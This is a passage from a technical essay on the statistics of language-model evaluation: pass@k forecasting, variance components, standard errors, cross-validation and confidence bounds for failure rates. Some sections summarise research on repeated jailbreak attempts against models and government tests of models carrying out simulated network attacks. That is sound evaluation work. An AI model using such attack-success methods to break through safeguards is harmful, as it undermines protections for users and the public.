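In some cases, the counts determine pass@k exactly. For example, if two attempts at the same task always have the same result, every task must have a success rate of 0 or 1, so pass@k equals the average success rate for every k. In general, the counts only limit pass@k to a range. Populations A and B are the two ends of this range for their own counts, because every population with the same three moments has a pass@k between theirs for every k above three.

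Singh and Singh calculated such ranges from public data by Brown and colleagues, who had sampled 10,000 answers to each problem. Singh and Singh treated the observed success rates as the true ones and worked out what an evaluator with unlimited problems of the same kind could learn from 16 or 64 attempts at each. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, GSM8K contains school word problems, and CodeContests contains programming tasks. The table gives the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

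| Benchmark and model | Share unsolved | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 0.067 | 0.0009 to 0.168 | 0.066 to 0.068 |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 0.031 | 0.00003 to 0.076 | 0.031 to 0.032 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.0021 | 0.0021 to 0.0048 | 0.0021 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 0.713 | 0.503 to 0.775 | 0.713 |

The range is very wide for MATH with 16 attempts and narrow for all four with 64. Singh and Singh chose these cases by hand, so the table doesn't show how often 64 attempts would be enough. The narrow ranges also assume that the evaluator knows the exact distribution of the counts, but the actual data sets contain only 127 to 140 problems.

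An evaluator can still compute a valid confidence interval for the share of problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts, even though that share is not identified and has no unbiased estimator. It cannot exceed the share unsolved after 16 attempts, which the evaluator can bound with a Clopper–Pearson interval. Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound: if the share unsolved after n attempts is q, the share unsolved after k attempts is at least q^(k/n). In simulated evaluations based on the smaller model's MATH results, the typical 95% interval for the share unsolved after 1,000 attempts ran from practically 0 to 0.417. That interval would support a claim that the model solves at least 58% of such problems within 1,000 attempts, but not a claim that any remain unsolved.

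The theorem doesn't apply to someone who cares only about a fixed list of tasks and records which count belongs to which task. Singh and Singh acknowledge that each task's success rate and pass@k are then identified. In practice this may not help much. If 16 attempts at a task all fail, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 17%, so its pass@1000 could be anything from 0 to almost 1.

### Forecasting with an assumed distribution

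Success at large k can matter a great deal, but making 1,000 attempts at every task is expensive, so forecasters assume a shape for the distribution of success rates. This assumption supplies the moments that the counts leave undetermined. Forecasters usually choose the Beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. After they estimate these from the counts, they calculate the share of tasks unsolved after k attempts as the product of (β + i)/(α + β + i) for i from 0 to k − 1. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this product is close to a constant times k^(−α) for large k. A small α means that many tasks have success rates near zero, so the unsolved share falls slowly.

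A Beta distribution with α = β = 3/2 has the same first three moments as populations A and B. With three attempts per task and enough tasks, a forecaster would arrive at this distribution for either population, and it would fit the counts perfectly.

| k | pass@k in A | Beta forecast | pass@k in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.781 |
| 4 | 0.840 | 0.836 | 0.828 |
| 10 | 0.972 | 0.944 | 0.874 |
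| 100 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.875 |

Suppose the forecaster holds back a fourth attempt at each task to check the forecast. In both populations the error at k = 4 is less than one percentage point. At k = 100 the forecast is still very good for A but is 12 points too high for B. Held-out attempts can test a forecast only up to the total number of attempts made at each task. Beyond that, the forecast depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and any Beta distribution implies that pass@k approaches 1 as k grows.

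Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit a single Beta distribution to the counts by maximum likelihood. They assume that each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with a fixed probability, which excludes attempts that learn from earlier ones. They give each new attempt to a problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts, because success rates near zero matter most for large k.

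They tested the method on math and programming problems and on a set of harmful requests, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 items. In one comparison, they used 10,000 attempts in total, or 50 to 100 per item on average, to forecast pass@k for k up to 1,000. Their forecasts were closer to the full record than those of two older methods. One older method fitted a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, and sometimes predicted success rates above 1. The other consistently underestimated pass@k for large k.

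This is good evidence that the Beta assumption works for these models and tasks up to about 1,000 attempts. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that even unlimited attempts at every problem would not guarantee a correct forecast, because the fitted curve may not match the actual success rates. A sample of 10,000 attempts also cannot measure success rates much below one in 10,000, which would matter for a company forecasting results over millions of attempts. Adaptive sampling directs more attempts to the hard problems, but Singh and Singh point out that it cannot identify pass@k for large k without a statistical model.

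Singh and Singh fitted the same kind of Beta model to the distribution of counts from 64 attempts per problem in their four cases. For GSM8K, the model predicted that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Their estimate from the 10,000 recorded attempts was 0.21%, with a 95% interval from 0.09% to 0.38%. That estimate is about 210 times the prediction, and even the bottom of the interval is more than 85 times the prediction.

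These factors depend on the convention for turning counts into success rates. Singh and Singh used the Jeffreys convention, which treats c successes in 10,000 attempts as a rate of (c + ½)/10,001, so that no task counts as impossible. The choice barely affects the GSM8K estimate, because every problem had at least one success. It matters more for CodeContests, where 87 of the 140 problems had no successes. There the unsolved share after 1,000 attempts is 71.3% with the raw rates and 67.8% with the adjusted ones, so the Beta forecast of 72.3% looks accurate against the raw rates but clearly too high against the adjusted ones.

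The GSM8K error comes from one problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. It solved every other problem more than 20% of the time. A smooth curve that fits the 126 easier problems has almost no weight near zero, where the hard problem's success rate lies. In Singh and Singh's calculation, 64 attempts per problem were enough to determine the answer almost exactly, so the counts were not the obstacle. The forecast of pass@1000 was wrong by only 0.2 percentage points, but it was badly wrong about how often the model still fails. In the other three cases, the forecast unsolved share was 6% to 43% too high.

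*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the Beta assumption to repeated attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests. One attack method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth, so comparing methods on a single attempt can mislead. To predict the share of requests for which no attempt will have succeeded after N attempts, the paper multiplies the share after n attempts by (n/N)^α. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts reduces that share to about 40% of its earlier value.

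The method was tested on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two automatic judges. It used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests on which at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in estimate.

The comparison slightly favors the forecast, since the plug-in estimate is known to be too low. It was below the reference value in 11 of the 12 combinations and equal to it in the other. Still, an error of 1.66 points is small. The errors were mostly in the unsafe direction, with the forecast understating the attackers' success in nine combinations, by as much as 6 points. In one of these, the forecast was 99.71% and the reference 99.97%, so the forecast share of resistant requests was 0.29% instead of 0.03%, almost ten times too high.

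The test also covers only a tenfold increase in attempts, on the same requests and with the same judges. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted parameters may change for different requests. They give a confidence interval for the forecast, but it reflects only the uncertainty in α. They calculate it as if the success rate after n attempts were known and the Beta shape were correct, so if the shape is wrong, the true value could be well outside the interval.

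A more flexible assumption is a mixture of several Beta distributions, which can represent separate groups of easy and hard tasks. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) use up to four Beta distributions and choose the number with a criterion that penalises extra parameters. They tested the method on 104 pairings of a model with a mathematics or science benchmark, with 80 recorded attempts per task. They fitted the mixture to five or ten attempts per task and compared its forecasts for k = 60 with unbiased estimates from all 80.

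With ten attempts, the mixture's average error for pass^60 was 4.9 percentage points, against 12.0 for the plug-in estimate. For the average of pass@1 to pass@60, the errors were 2.9 and 5.1 points. When k was no larger than the number of attempts, the unbiased estimator was more accurate than the mixture in all six comparisons. Tironi and colleagues therefore recommend the unbiased estimator when there are at least k attempts and the mixture when there are fewer.

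A more flexible distribution cannot supply the missing moments. Five attempts per task determine only five moments, while a mixture of two Beta distributions has five parameters and a mixture of four has eleven. On the largest benchmark, which has 3,600 questions, the criterion selected a single Beta distribution for every model with five attempts per question. The forecasts there had an average error of only 1.4 points, so a single Beta distribution was evidently close enough for k = 60.

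Tironi and colleagues also checked their 95% confidence intervals on 20 models, using five attempts at each of 30 competition problems. Every interval contained the estimate from 80 attempts, but this was an easy test. The intervals were 25 to 30 points wide because they allowed for a different choice of problems, while the estimates came from the same 30 problems. Like the interval of Feng and colleagues, these intervals rely on the statistical model being right, and a check at k = 60 gives little evidence about k = 10,000.

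## Variance of scores

The width of a confidence interval depends on how much the scores vary, and an evaluator who asks for "the variance" could want any of four quantities:

- The variance of a single score is the spread of scores when the evaluator draws a random prompt each time and takes one response to it.
- The within-prompt variance, W, is the spread among repeated responses to one prompt, averaged over prompts.
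- The between-prompt variance, B, is the spread of the prompts' own average scores.
- The variance of the reported estimate is the spread of the benchmark score over repetitions of the whole evaluation.

By the law of total variance, the variance of a single score is W + B. We can check this for pass/fail scores. If the model's success rate on a prompt is ρ, the score of one response to that prompt has variance ρ(1 − ρ), so W is the average of ρ(1 − ρ) over prompts, and B is the variance of ρ. Let p be the average of ρ. Then W is p minus the average of ρ², and B is the average of ρ² minus p², so they add up to p(1 − p), which is the variance of a single pass/fail score.

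An evaluator who draws M prompts at random and takes R responses to each reports the average of all the scores. The variance of that average is

(B + W/R)/M.

More prompts reduce both parts. More responses per prompt reduce only the within-prompt part.

Given n independent scores, the usual estimator of the variance of a single score is the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean, divided by n − 1. Squared deviations from the true mean would add up to n times the variance on average. Using the sample mean instead lowers the sum by n times the squared distance between the two means, which on average equals the variance. Dividing by n − 1 therefore makes the estimator unbiased. However, if scores have no upper limit, no sample gives an upper confidence bound on the variance without further assumptions.

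### One response per prompt

We can again compare a model that is right half the time on every prompt with one that is always right on half the prompts and always wrong on the rest.

| Variance | Right half the time on every prompt | Always right on half the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Of a single score | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Within prompts (W) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Between prompts (B) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Of the average over 100 new prompts, 1 response each | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
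| Of the average over 100 new prompts, 10 responses each | 0.00025 | 0.0025 |

With one response to each freshly drawn prompt, each model's scores behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. The total variation distance between the two models' data distributions is 0 at every sample size, so W is not identified. If a coin flip picks one of the two models, no method of estimating W has an average error below 0.125, and an evaluator can achieve that error by always reporting 0.125. The evaluator can still use the data to bound W from above, because W cannot exceed the total variance, which can be estimated.

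Recording the text of each prompt helps only if the evaluator assumes that similar prompts have similar success rates. Without that assumption, the second model could be right on any half of the prompts.

Two responses per prompt are enough to estimate W. They disagree with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ), so half the disagreement rate is an unbiased estimate of W. For the models in the table, the disagreement rates are ½ and 0, which give estimates of 0.25 and 0. For scores that aren't pass/fail, the estimate is half the average squared difference between the two responses' scores. Subtracting the estimate of W from an unbiased estimate of the total variance gives an unbiased estimate of B.

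The disagreement rate is an ordinary proportion, so it also has an exact confidence interval. If 20 of 200 prompts give two conflicting results, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the disagreement rate runs from about 6% to 15%, which gives an interval for W of about 0.03 to 0.075.

Each second response uses a sample that could have gone to a new prompt. If prompts are plentiful and the evaluator can collect T responses in total, the variance of the benchmark score is (R·B + W)/T, which is smallest when R is 1. Taking one response per prompt is therefore best for estimating the average score, but the evaluator can't estimate how the variance splits from those responses. An evaluator who wants both estimates can take two responses to a random subset of prompts and one to each of the rest, with most prompts getting only one.

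Calibration raises the same problem. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability c of rain each day, and it rains on a share η(c) of the days with that forecast. The squared calibration error is the average of (η(c) − c)². If no forecast recurs, the evaluator has only one label y for each value of c, equal to 1 for rain and 0 otherwise. The average of (y − c)² is the squared calibration error plus the average of η(c)(1 − η(c)), the variance of the labels that share a forecast, which cannot be estimated from one label. With two independent labels for the same c, the product (y₁ − c)(y₂ − c) averages to the squared calibration error. Evaluators who have only one label usually group nearby forecasts, which assumes that η changes little within a group.

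### Standard errors for new prompts and for a fixed list

The standard error of a benchmark score is the square root of the variance of the reported estimate. If the prompts are independent random draws, the evaluator can compute it without separating W from B. The evaluator first averages the R responses to each prompt. The M averages are independent and have the same variance, B + W/R, whatever the split between the two parts. Their sample variance divided by M is therefore an unbiased estimate of the variance of the benchmark score, even when R is 1. (Its square root is slightly biased, since the standard deviation has no unbiased estimator.)

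Treating all the responses as independent draws gives a much smaller standard error. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.4825. Its standard error was 0.073 when they computed it from the task averages and 0.025 when they pooled all 400 results as if each came from a separate task. For uniform success rates, B is 1/12, so even unlimited attempts at 20 tasks leave a standard error of about 0.065. The pooled figure shrinks towards 0 with more attempts.

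If a claim is only about those 20 tasks, the tasks are fixed and the variance of the average is W/(RM), with W averaged over the 20 tasks. In the simulation this gave a standard error of about 0.020. The pooled figure of 0.025 is therefore too large for such a claim, though it is too small for a claim about new tasks.

For a fixed list of prompts, the evaluator has to separate W from B. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of a model on fixed prompts, and its method requires at least two draws per prompt whenever it reports uncertainty. With only one response per prompt, the ordinary formula still gives a conservative answer. On average, it overstates the variance of the benchmark score by roughly B/M, so the standard error tends to be too large.

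When a model is run several times on a fixed list of questions, the results on each question give a much more precise estimate of the variation than the overall scores do. Wang considers 100 questions that a model answers correctly half the time, with five runs. The variance can be computed from the five overall scores, or computed from the five results on each question and then averaged over questions. Both estimates are unbiased, but the first has a variance about 500 times as large because it uses only five numbers, while the second averages 100 separate estimates of the within-prompt variance.

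An evaluator who estimates B from the variance of the prompt averages must subtract an estimate of W/R, because that variance is B + W/R. If B is a quarter of W and there are five responses per prompt, skipping the subtraction makes the estimate of B 80% too high, however many prompts are used. Wang tested a similar case for differences between models, using 1,000 recorded answers to each question in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. With five answers per question and no correction, the typical error was about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

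### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Most evaluations compare models, and the models usually answer the same prompts. If prompts that are hard for model A are also hard for model B, part of the variation cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other on each prompt. Statisticians call this a paired comparison. With R responses from each model to each of M prompts, the variance of the difference in average score is

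[variance of (ρ_A − ρ_B) + (W_A + W_B)/R]/M,

where ρ_A and ρ_B are the two models' success rates on a prompt, and W_A and W_B are their within-prompt variances. If the models answered separate sets of prompts, the first term would be the sum of their between-prompt variances, which is usually much larger. Pairing does nothing to the within-prompt terms, because the two models' responses to a given prompt are independent.

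Wang's measurements from December 2025 cover more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. The following are Wang's figures for typical pairs of models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts, one answer each | 6% | 11% |
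| Separate prompts, many answers averaged | 4% | 8% |
| Same prompts, one answer each | 4% | 8% |
| Same prompts, many answers averaged | 1–2% | 2–4% |

These numbers follow from the formula. At 50% accuracy, the variance of a single score is 0.25. Wang found that a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p fits the spread of success rates well, and under that distribution half of the variance is within prompts. Comparing two models on separate prompts, with one answer per prompt, then gives a standard error of √(0.5/164), or 5.5%. Averaging many answers per prompt removes the within-prompt half, and using the same prompts for both models removes nearly all of the between-prompt half if the models have very similar strengths, so either step alone lowers the standard error to 3.9%. Doing both leaves only the variance from real differences between the models' success rates.

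In paired comparisons on most of the benchmarks Wang studied, the within-prompt variance, which comes from the randomness of the answers, was larger than the variance from the choice of questions. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of the standard error from the randomness of the answers. It was about one sixth for two training runs that began from the same model and were tested on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. In that comparison, averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with single answers. Reaching the same precision with single answers would take about 18 times as many questions.

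Wang also tried this on the actual training runs. The difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per question, and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model). This is close to the 3.6 expected from the measured components if the difference itself stays the same across checkpoints. Consecutive checkpoints are different models, so the result applies to their average.

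The split between within-prompt and between-prompt variance depends on the sampling settings. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what short programs do, most of the variance was within prompts at a temperature of 0.8 and between prompts at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Wang's data come only from benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring, so other kinds of scores may behave differently.

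Pairing helps less when the evaluator has only one answer per question from each model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six open models of about seven billion parameters on 1,497 multiple-choice questions. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference by about a fifth, to 0.0128, but five of the 15 pairs differed significantly with or without it. Only three of those five differences remained significant after a correction for making 15 comparisons. In a simulation with four equally good models and no such correction, 19% of evaluations found at least one false difference.

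### Prompts that come in groups

All these formulas assume that the prompts are independent draws. Miller's clustered standard error, the starting point for most later work on language models, handles grouped prompts, such as several questions about one passage. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from each score, sums these deviations within each group, squares each sum, and adds the squares. Dividing by n², where n is the number of questions, gives essentially Miller's estimate of the variance. If the questions in a group tend to succeed or fail together, their deviations tend to have the same sign, so the group's sum is large. If the questions are unrelated, the deviations tend to cancel, and the formula gives about the same answer as the ordinary one.

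For groups of equal size g, clustering multiplies the variance by about 1 + r(g − 1), where r is the correlation between two scores in the same group. With ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large and the standard error is 1.7 times as large. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes with 250 groups of 8 to 24 questions, the clustered standard error averaged 1.4 to 2.1 times the ordinary one.

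Repeated responses to the same prompt also form a group. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow training can make a model misbehave more widely, groups each prompt with its paraphrases and every response to them. It treats these groups, not the individual responses, as the independent units. Similarly, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole groups rather than single scores when it uses the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

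The right grouping depends on how the evaluator chose the prompts. If the passages were drawn at random from many possible passages, the evaluator should group by passage. If a benchmark covers 14 subjects and the claim concerns only those 14, the evaluator does not need to group by subject, even though scores within a subject are correlated, because the subjects were not randomly selected. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues for this principle.

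Miller's formula is reliable only with many groups. With C groups of equal size, its estimate averages about 1 − 1/C times the correct value, because the group averages tend to be closer to the overall sample average than to the true mean. Multiplying by C/(C − 1) corrects this bias, just as dividing by n − 1 does for single scores. The estimate is also very noisy when C is small, so the usual margin of 1.96 standard errors is too narrow. With ten groups, about 2.26 standard errors is more appropriate. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the conventional minimum and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test designed for a 5% false-positive rate can have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

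Small benchmarks have a similar problem even without groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that error bars based on the normal approximation are adequate for thousands of questions but not for fewer than a few hundred. If a sample contains no failures, the paired and clustered formulas, like the ordinary one, give a standard error of 0.

### The variance of a pass@k estimate

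If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the unbiased estimate of pass@k is 1 − g, where g = C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) is the fraction of k-attempt subsets that contain only failures. An unbiased estimate of the variance of this estimate requires at least 2k attempts.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let q be the probability that an attempt fails, so that g averages q^k. The variance of 1 − g is the same as the variance of g, which is

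E[g²] − q^(2k).

The square of the observed g is an unbiased estimate of E[g²]. The variance therefore has an unbiased estimator from n attempts exactly when q^(2k) has one. By the polynomial test, which *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, this requires n to be at least 2k. When n is large enough, the unbiased estimate of the variance is

g² − C(n − c, 2k)/C(n, 2k).

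For k = 1, this is the rule that estimating a variance takes at least two observations. Milletarì and Kundu also give an exact formula for the variance of g as a function of q, which averages over the possible overlaps between two random sets of k attempts. If two sets share r attempts, both contain only failures with probability q^(2k − r), so the pair contributes q^(2k − r) − q^(2k), which is zero when the sets don't overlap.

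Having 2k attempts does not make the variance estimate useful. Take k = 5, n = 10 and a true success rate of 0.2. The pass@5 estimate has a true variance of 0.083, or a standard deviation of 0.29. The unbiased estimate of that variance is 0 if no attempt succeeds, 0.25 if one does, 0.049 if two do and 0.007 if three do. It is correct on average, but none of these values is close to 0.083.

Generating more answers per problem reduces the variance of a pass@k estimate. In *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated 32 answers per problem with one model to estimate pass@k for k up to 16, and 128 with another for k up to 32, so they had at least 2k answers per problem in the first case and 4k in the second.

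Evaluators with fewer than 2k attempts often substitute the observed success rate into the exact variance formula. The resulting estimate is biased, and it is 0 whenever all the attempts succeed or all fail. Evaluators can instead convert a confidence interval for the success rate into one for pass@k, which works for any number of attempts and doesn't require the variance. If two of ten attempts succeed, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the success rate is about 0.025 to 0.556, which gives an interval of about 0.12 to 0.98 for pass@5.

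The 2k condition also does not affect the standard error of a benchmark's pass@k over freshly drawn tasks. The evaluator needs only k attempts at each task, because the estimates for different tasks are independent and their sample variance already includes every source of variation. The condition does apply to a fixed list of tasks, because the evaluator needs the variance of each task's own estimate.

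### Cross-validation

Some evaluations concern a training method rather than a finished model. For example, a developer may want to know how accurate a harmful-text classifier would be on average if trained on a thousand labelled examples. The measured accuracy depends on both the training and the test examples, and the developer may have too few labelled examples to set many aside for testing.

K-fold cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing. It divides n examples into K blocks of b examples each, trains a model on all but one block, measures its errors on the remaining block, and repeats this for every block. The average of the n errors is an unbiased estimate of the training method's expected error when training on n − b examples.

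Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, prove that its variance has no unbiased estimator that works for all distributions. Symmetry between the examples leaves only three parameters in the covariances of the errors:

- σ² is the variance of a single error.
- ω is the covariance of two errors in the same block, which arise from the same trained model.
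- γ is the covariance of two errors in different blocks, whose models share most of their training examples and also train on each other's test examples.

The variance of the cross-validation average is then

[σ² + (b − 1)ω + (n − b)γ]/n.

No estimator of this variance is unbiased in every case. Such an estimator could use only squares of errors and products of two errors, because terms of any other order would introduce moments that are not in the formula. Let μ be the expected error. The square of one error averages σ² + μ², the product of two errors in the same block averages ω + μ², and the product of two errors in different blocks averages γ + μ². To match the formula, the estimator must give these three kinds of term total weights of 1/n, (b − 1)/n and (n − b)/n. These weights add up to 1, so the estimator's average contains an extra μ², which would cancel only if the weights added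 up to 0.

If two errors were independent, their product would average exactly μ², and the evaluator could subtract it to cancel the unknown mean. Bengio and Grandvalet show that this works with several independent training sets, each with its own independent test set. There γ is 0, so the weight on products from different sets can be chosen to cancel μ². In cross-validation, every pair of errors may be correlated to an unknown degree. The data contain only one observation of the overall average, and no one can estimate a variance from one observation without further assumptions. Repeating cross-validation on the same examples with different blocks does not help, because the repetitions are not independent.

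How much this matters depends on the size of ω and γ. Bengio and Grandvalet ran simulations in which a linear regression predicts a number from 30 inputs. In the simplest one, they trained ten models on independent training sets and tested each on its own test set. Across 100,000 repetitions, a variance estimate that ignored the correlation between errors from the same model was far too low on average, even for large samples, while an estimate that included the correlation was accurate.

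They then measured the components for ten-fold cross-validation. With well-behaved data, γ contributed a large share of the variance in small samples and very little in large ones, where every training set led to nearly the same model. When they made 5% of the examples outliers, with inputs 100 times as variable as the rest, γ contributed about as much as σ², even with up to 20 training examples per fitted parameter. Ignoring the correlations would have missed roughly half of the variance.

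This problem does not arise when an evaluator tests one finished language model on independent prompts, because the errors are then independent and the ordinary variance estimator is unbiased. The theorem is also limited to estimators that use only the errors and must work for every training method. For a particular method, the variance may have an unbiased estimator that uses the original examples. Suppose the method predicts every new number by the average of its training numbers, and the error is the squared difference. The expected error is then a multiple of the variance of the numbers, which has degree 2, so its square has degree 4. The variance of the cross-validation average also has degree at most 4, so it can be estimated without bias from any four or more examples.

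One way around the theorem is to repeat the entire procedure on independent data sets. The sample variance of the results is then unbiased, but every repetition needs more data, and a few repetitions give a poor estimate. With ten roughly normal results, the standard deviation of the estimated variance is almost half the true variance.

In 2014 the statisticians Qing Wang and Bruce Lindsay offered another reply, an unbiased variance estimator for any U-statistic whose kernel takes at most half of the sample. The reasoning is the same as for pass@k. Two non-overlapping sets of examples give independent values of the kernel, so the average product over such pairs is an unbiased estimate of the squared mean. For a training method, the kernel is the error of a model trained on t examples and tested on one more, so t + 1 can be at most n/2. With 1,000 examples, ten-fold cross-validation trains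 on 900 at a time, but this variance estimator allows at most 499. The unbiased variance estimate therefore applies to a score that measures the expected error after training on about half as much data, and that error is usually higher.

The remaining option is to give up exact unbiasedness and rely on large samples. If changing a few training examples barely affects the trained model, ω and γ may become so small that σ²/n accounts for nearly all of the variance. The ordinary standard error is then approximately right, and with a normal approximation it gives a confidence interval whose coverage approaches the stated level as n grows. This guarantee depends on how stable the training method is and how quickly the correlations shrink. In the simulation with outliers, the correlations were still large at 600 training examples.

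## The rate of failures in a test sample

If K of n draws fail, K/n is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate p. But an evaluator who sees no failures still needs a confidence bound to know how high p could be. One such bound is valid at every sample size without approximation.

### Inverting the binomial tails

With independent draws, K follows the binomial distribution, so it equals k with probability C(n,k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k). In 1934 Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson used these probabilities to construct an interval for p. The upper limit U is the value of p at which a count at or below the observed one has probability 2.5%. The lower limit L is the value of p at which a count at or above the observed one has probability 2.5%. L is 0 when K is 0, and U is 1 when K is n. For example, two failures in 100 draws give a 95% interval from 0.24% to 7.0%.

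The upper limit U falls below the true rate p only when the observed count K is so low that, at rate p, counts that low or lower have a total probability below 2.5%. Let k* be the highest such count. Then U is too low only if K is at most k*, which happens less than 2.5% of the time. The same argument applies to the lower limit, so the interval misses p at most 5% of the time, whatever p and n are. It usually misses less often, because K takes only whole values and the tail probabilities rarely come to exactly 2.5%.

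*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) applies the interval to repeated responses to a single prompt, where p is the chance that the model answers that prompt harmfully. In the paper's example, no harmful response appeared at a temperature of 0.7, so the lower limit stayed at 0, because ordinary sampling can't show that p is above zero until a harmful response appears. At a temperature of 1.0, four harmful responses appeared, and the limits jumped each time.

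### When nothing fails

For an evaluator who only wants an upper bound, the whole 5% can go on one side. With no failures in n draws, the bound is the rate at which a clean sample has probability 5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Since −log 0.05 is about 3.0, U is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. A two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for the upper side, so its upper limit is about 3.7/n.

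| Draws without a failure | One-sided 95% bound | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 31% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.037% |

The evaluator should choose between the two-sided interval and the 3/n bound before seeing the data. If they plan a two-sided interval but switch to 3/n after a sample with no failures, the interval they report can miss the true rate about 6% of the time instead of 5%.

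Certifying a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million draws without a failure, 4.7 million with one failure, or 6.3 million with two. A model whose true rate is one in 10 million, far better than the claim, can still fall short, because a test of 3 million draws has a 26% chance of producing at least one failure. An evaluator who plans from the start for 4.7 million draws and allows one failure would pass the same model 92% of the time.

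### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

Some of the most closely watched evaluations report small counts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint of the same model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

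| Model | Complete attacks | 95% Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The intervals are very wide, but a single complete attack proves that the model can carry one out, because a success rate of zero would never produce one. The lower limit of 6.7% also matters if an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with at least that probability, ten attempts have at least a 50% chance of producing a success. These results concern attacks on this simulated network, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI notes that the network has no active defenders and that the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

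Fisher's exact test compares two models by taking their total number of successes as given and computing how often chance alone would split those successes between them at least as unevenly as observed. For 3 of 10 against Opus 4.6's 0 of 10, that probability is 0.21, so those two results alone don't show that Mythos Preview is better. But AISI had given six earlier models a total of 40 attempts with the same budget, and none succeeded. For 3 of 10 against 0 of 40, the probability is 0.006. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview completes the attack more often than the earlier models did on average, though not that it outperforms each of them.

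The improvement between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview is less certain. The earlier checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, a difference for which Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.37. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, a test would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at "Cooling Tower", an exact test that combines the results from both attacks gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

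### Many responses to few prompts

Suppose the evaluator draws 100 prompts at random, takes ten responses to each, and sees no failures. The correct upper bound on the average failure rate over the whole distribution of prompts is 3.0%. Treating the responses as 1,000 independent draws would wrongly give a bound of 0.30%.

Let ρ be the failure rate on a given prompt, so that p is the average of ρ over prompts. The probability that a random prompt gives ten clean responses is the average of (1 − ρ)^10, which is at most the average of 1 − ρ, or 1 − p. The probability that all 100 prompts are clean is therefore at most (1 − p)^100, and setting this equal to 5% gives p = 2.95%.

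No valid method can do much better without further assumptions. A model might always fail on 2.9% of prompts and never fail on the rest. The evaluator's sample would include none of those bad prompts about 5% of the time, and the nine extra responses per prompt would not change that.

An assumption about how concentrated the failures are can lower the bound. If the evaluator knows that no prompt's failure rate ρ exceeds m, the average of (1 − ρ)^10 is at most 1 − p · (1 − (1 − m)^10)/m.

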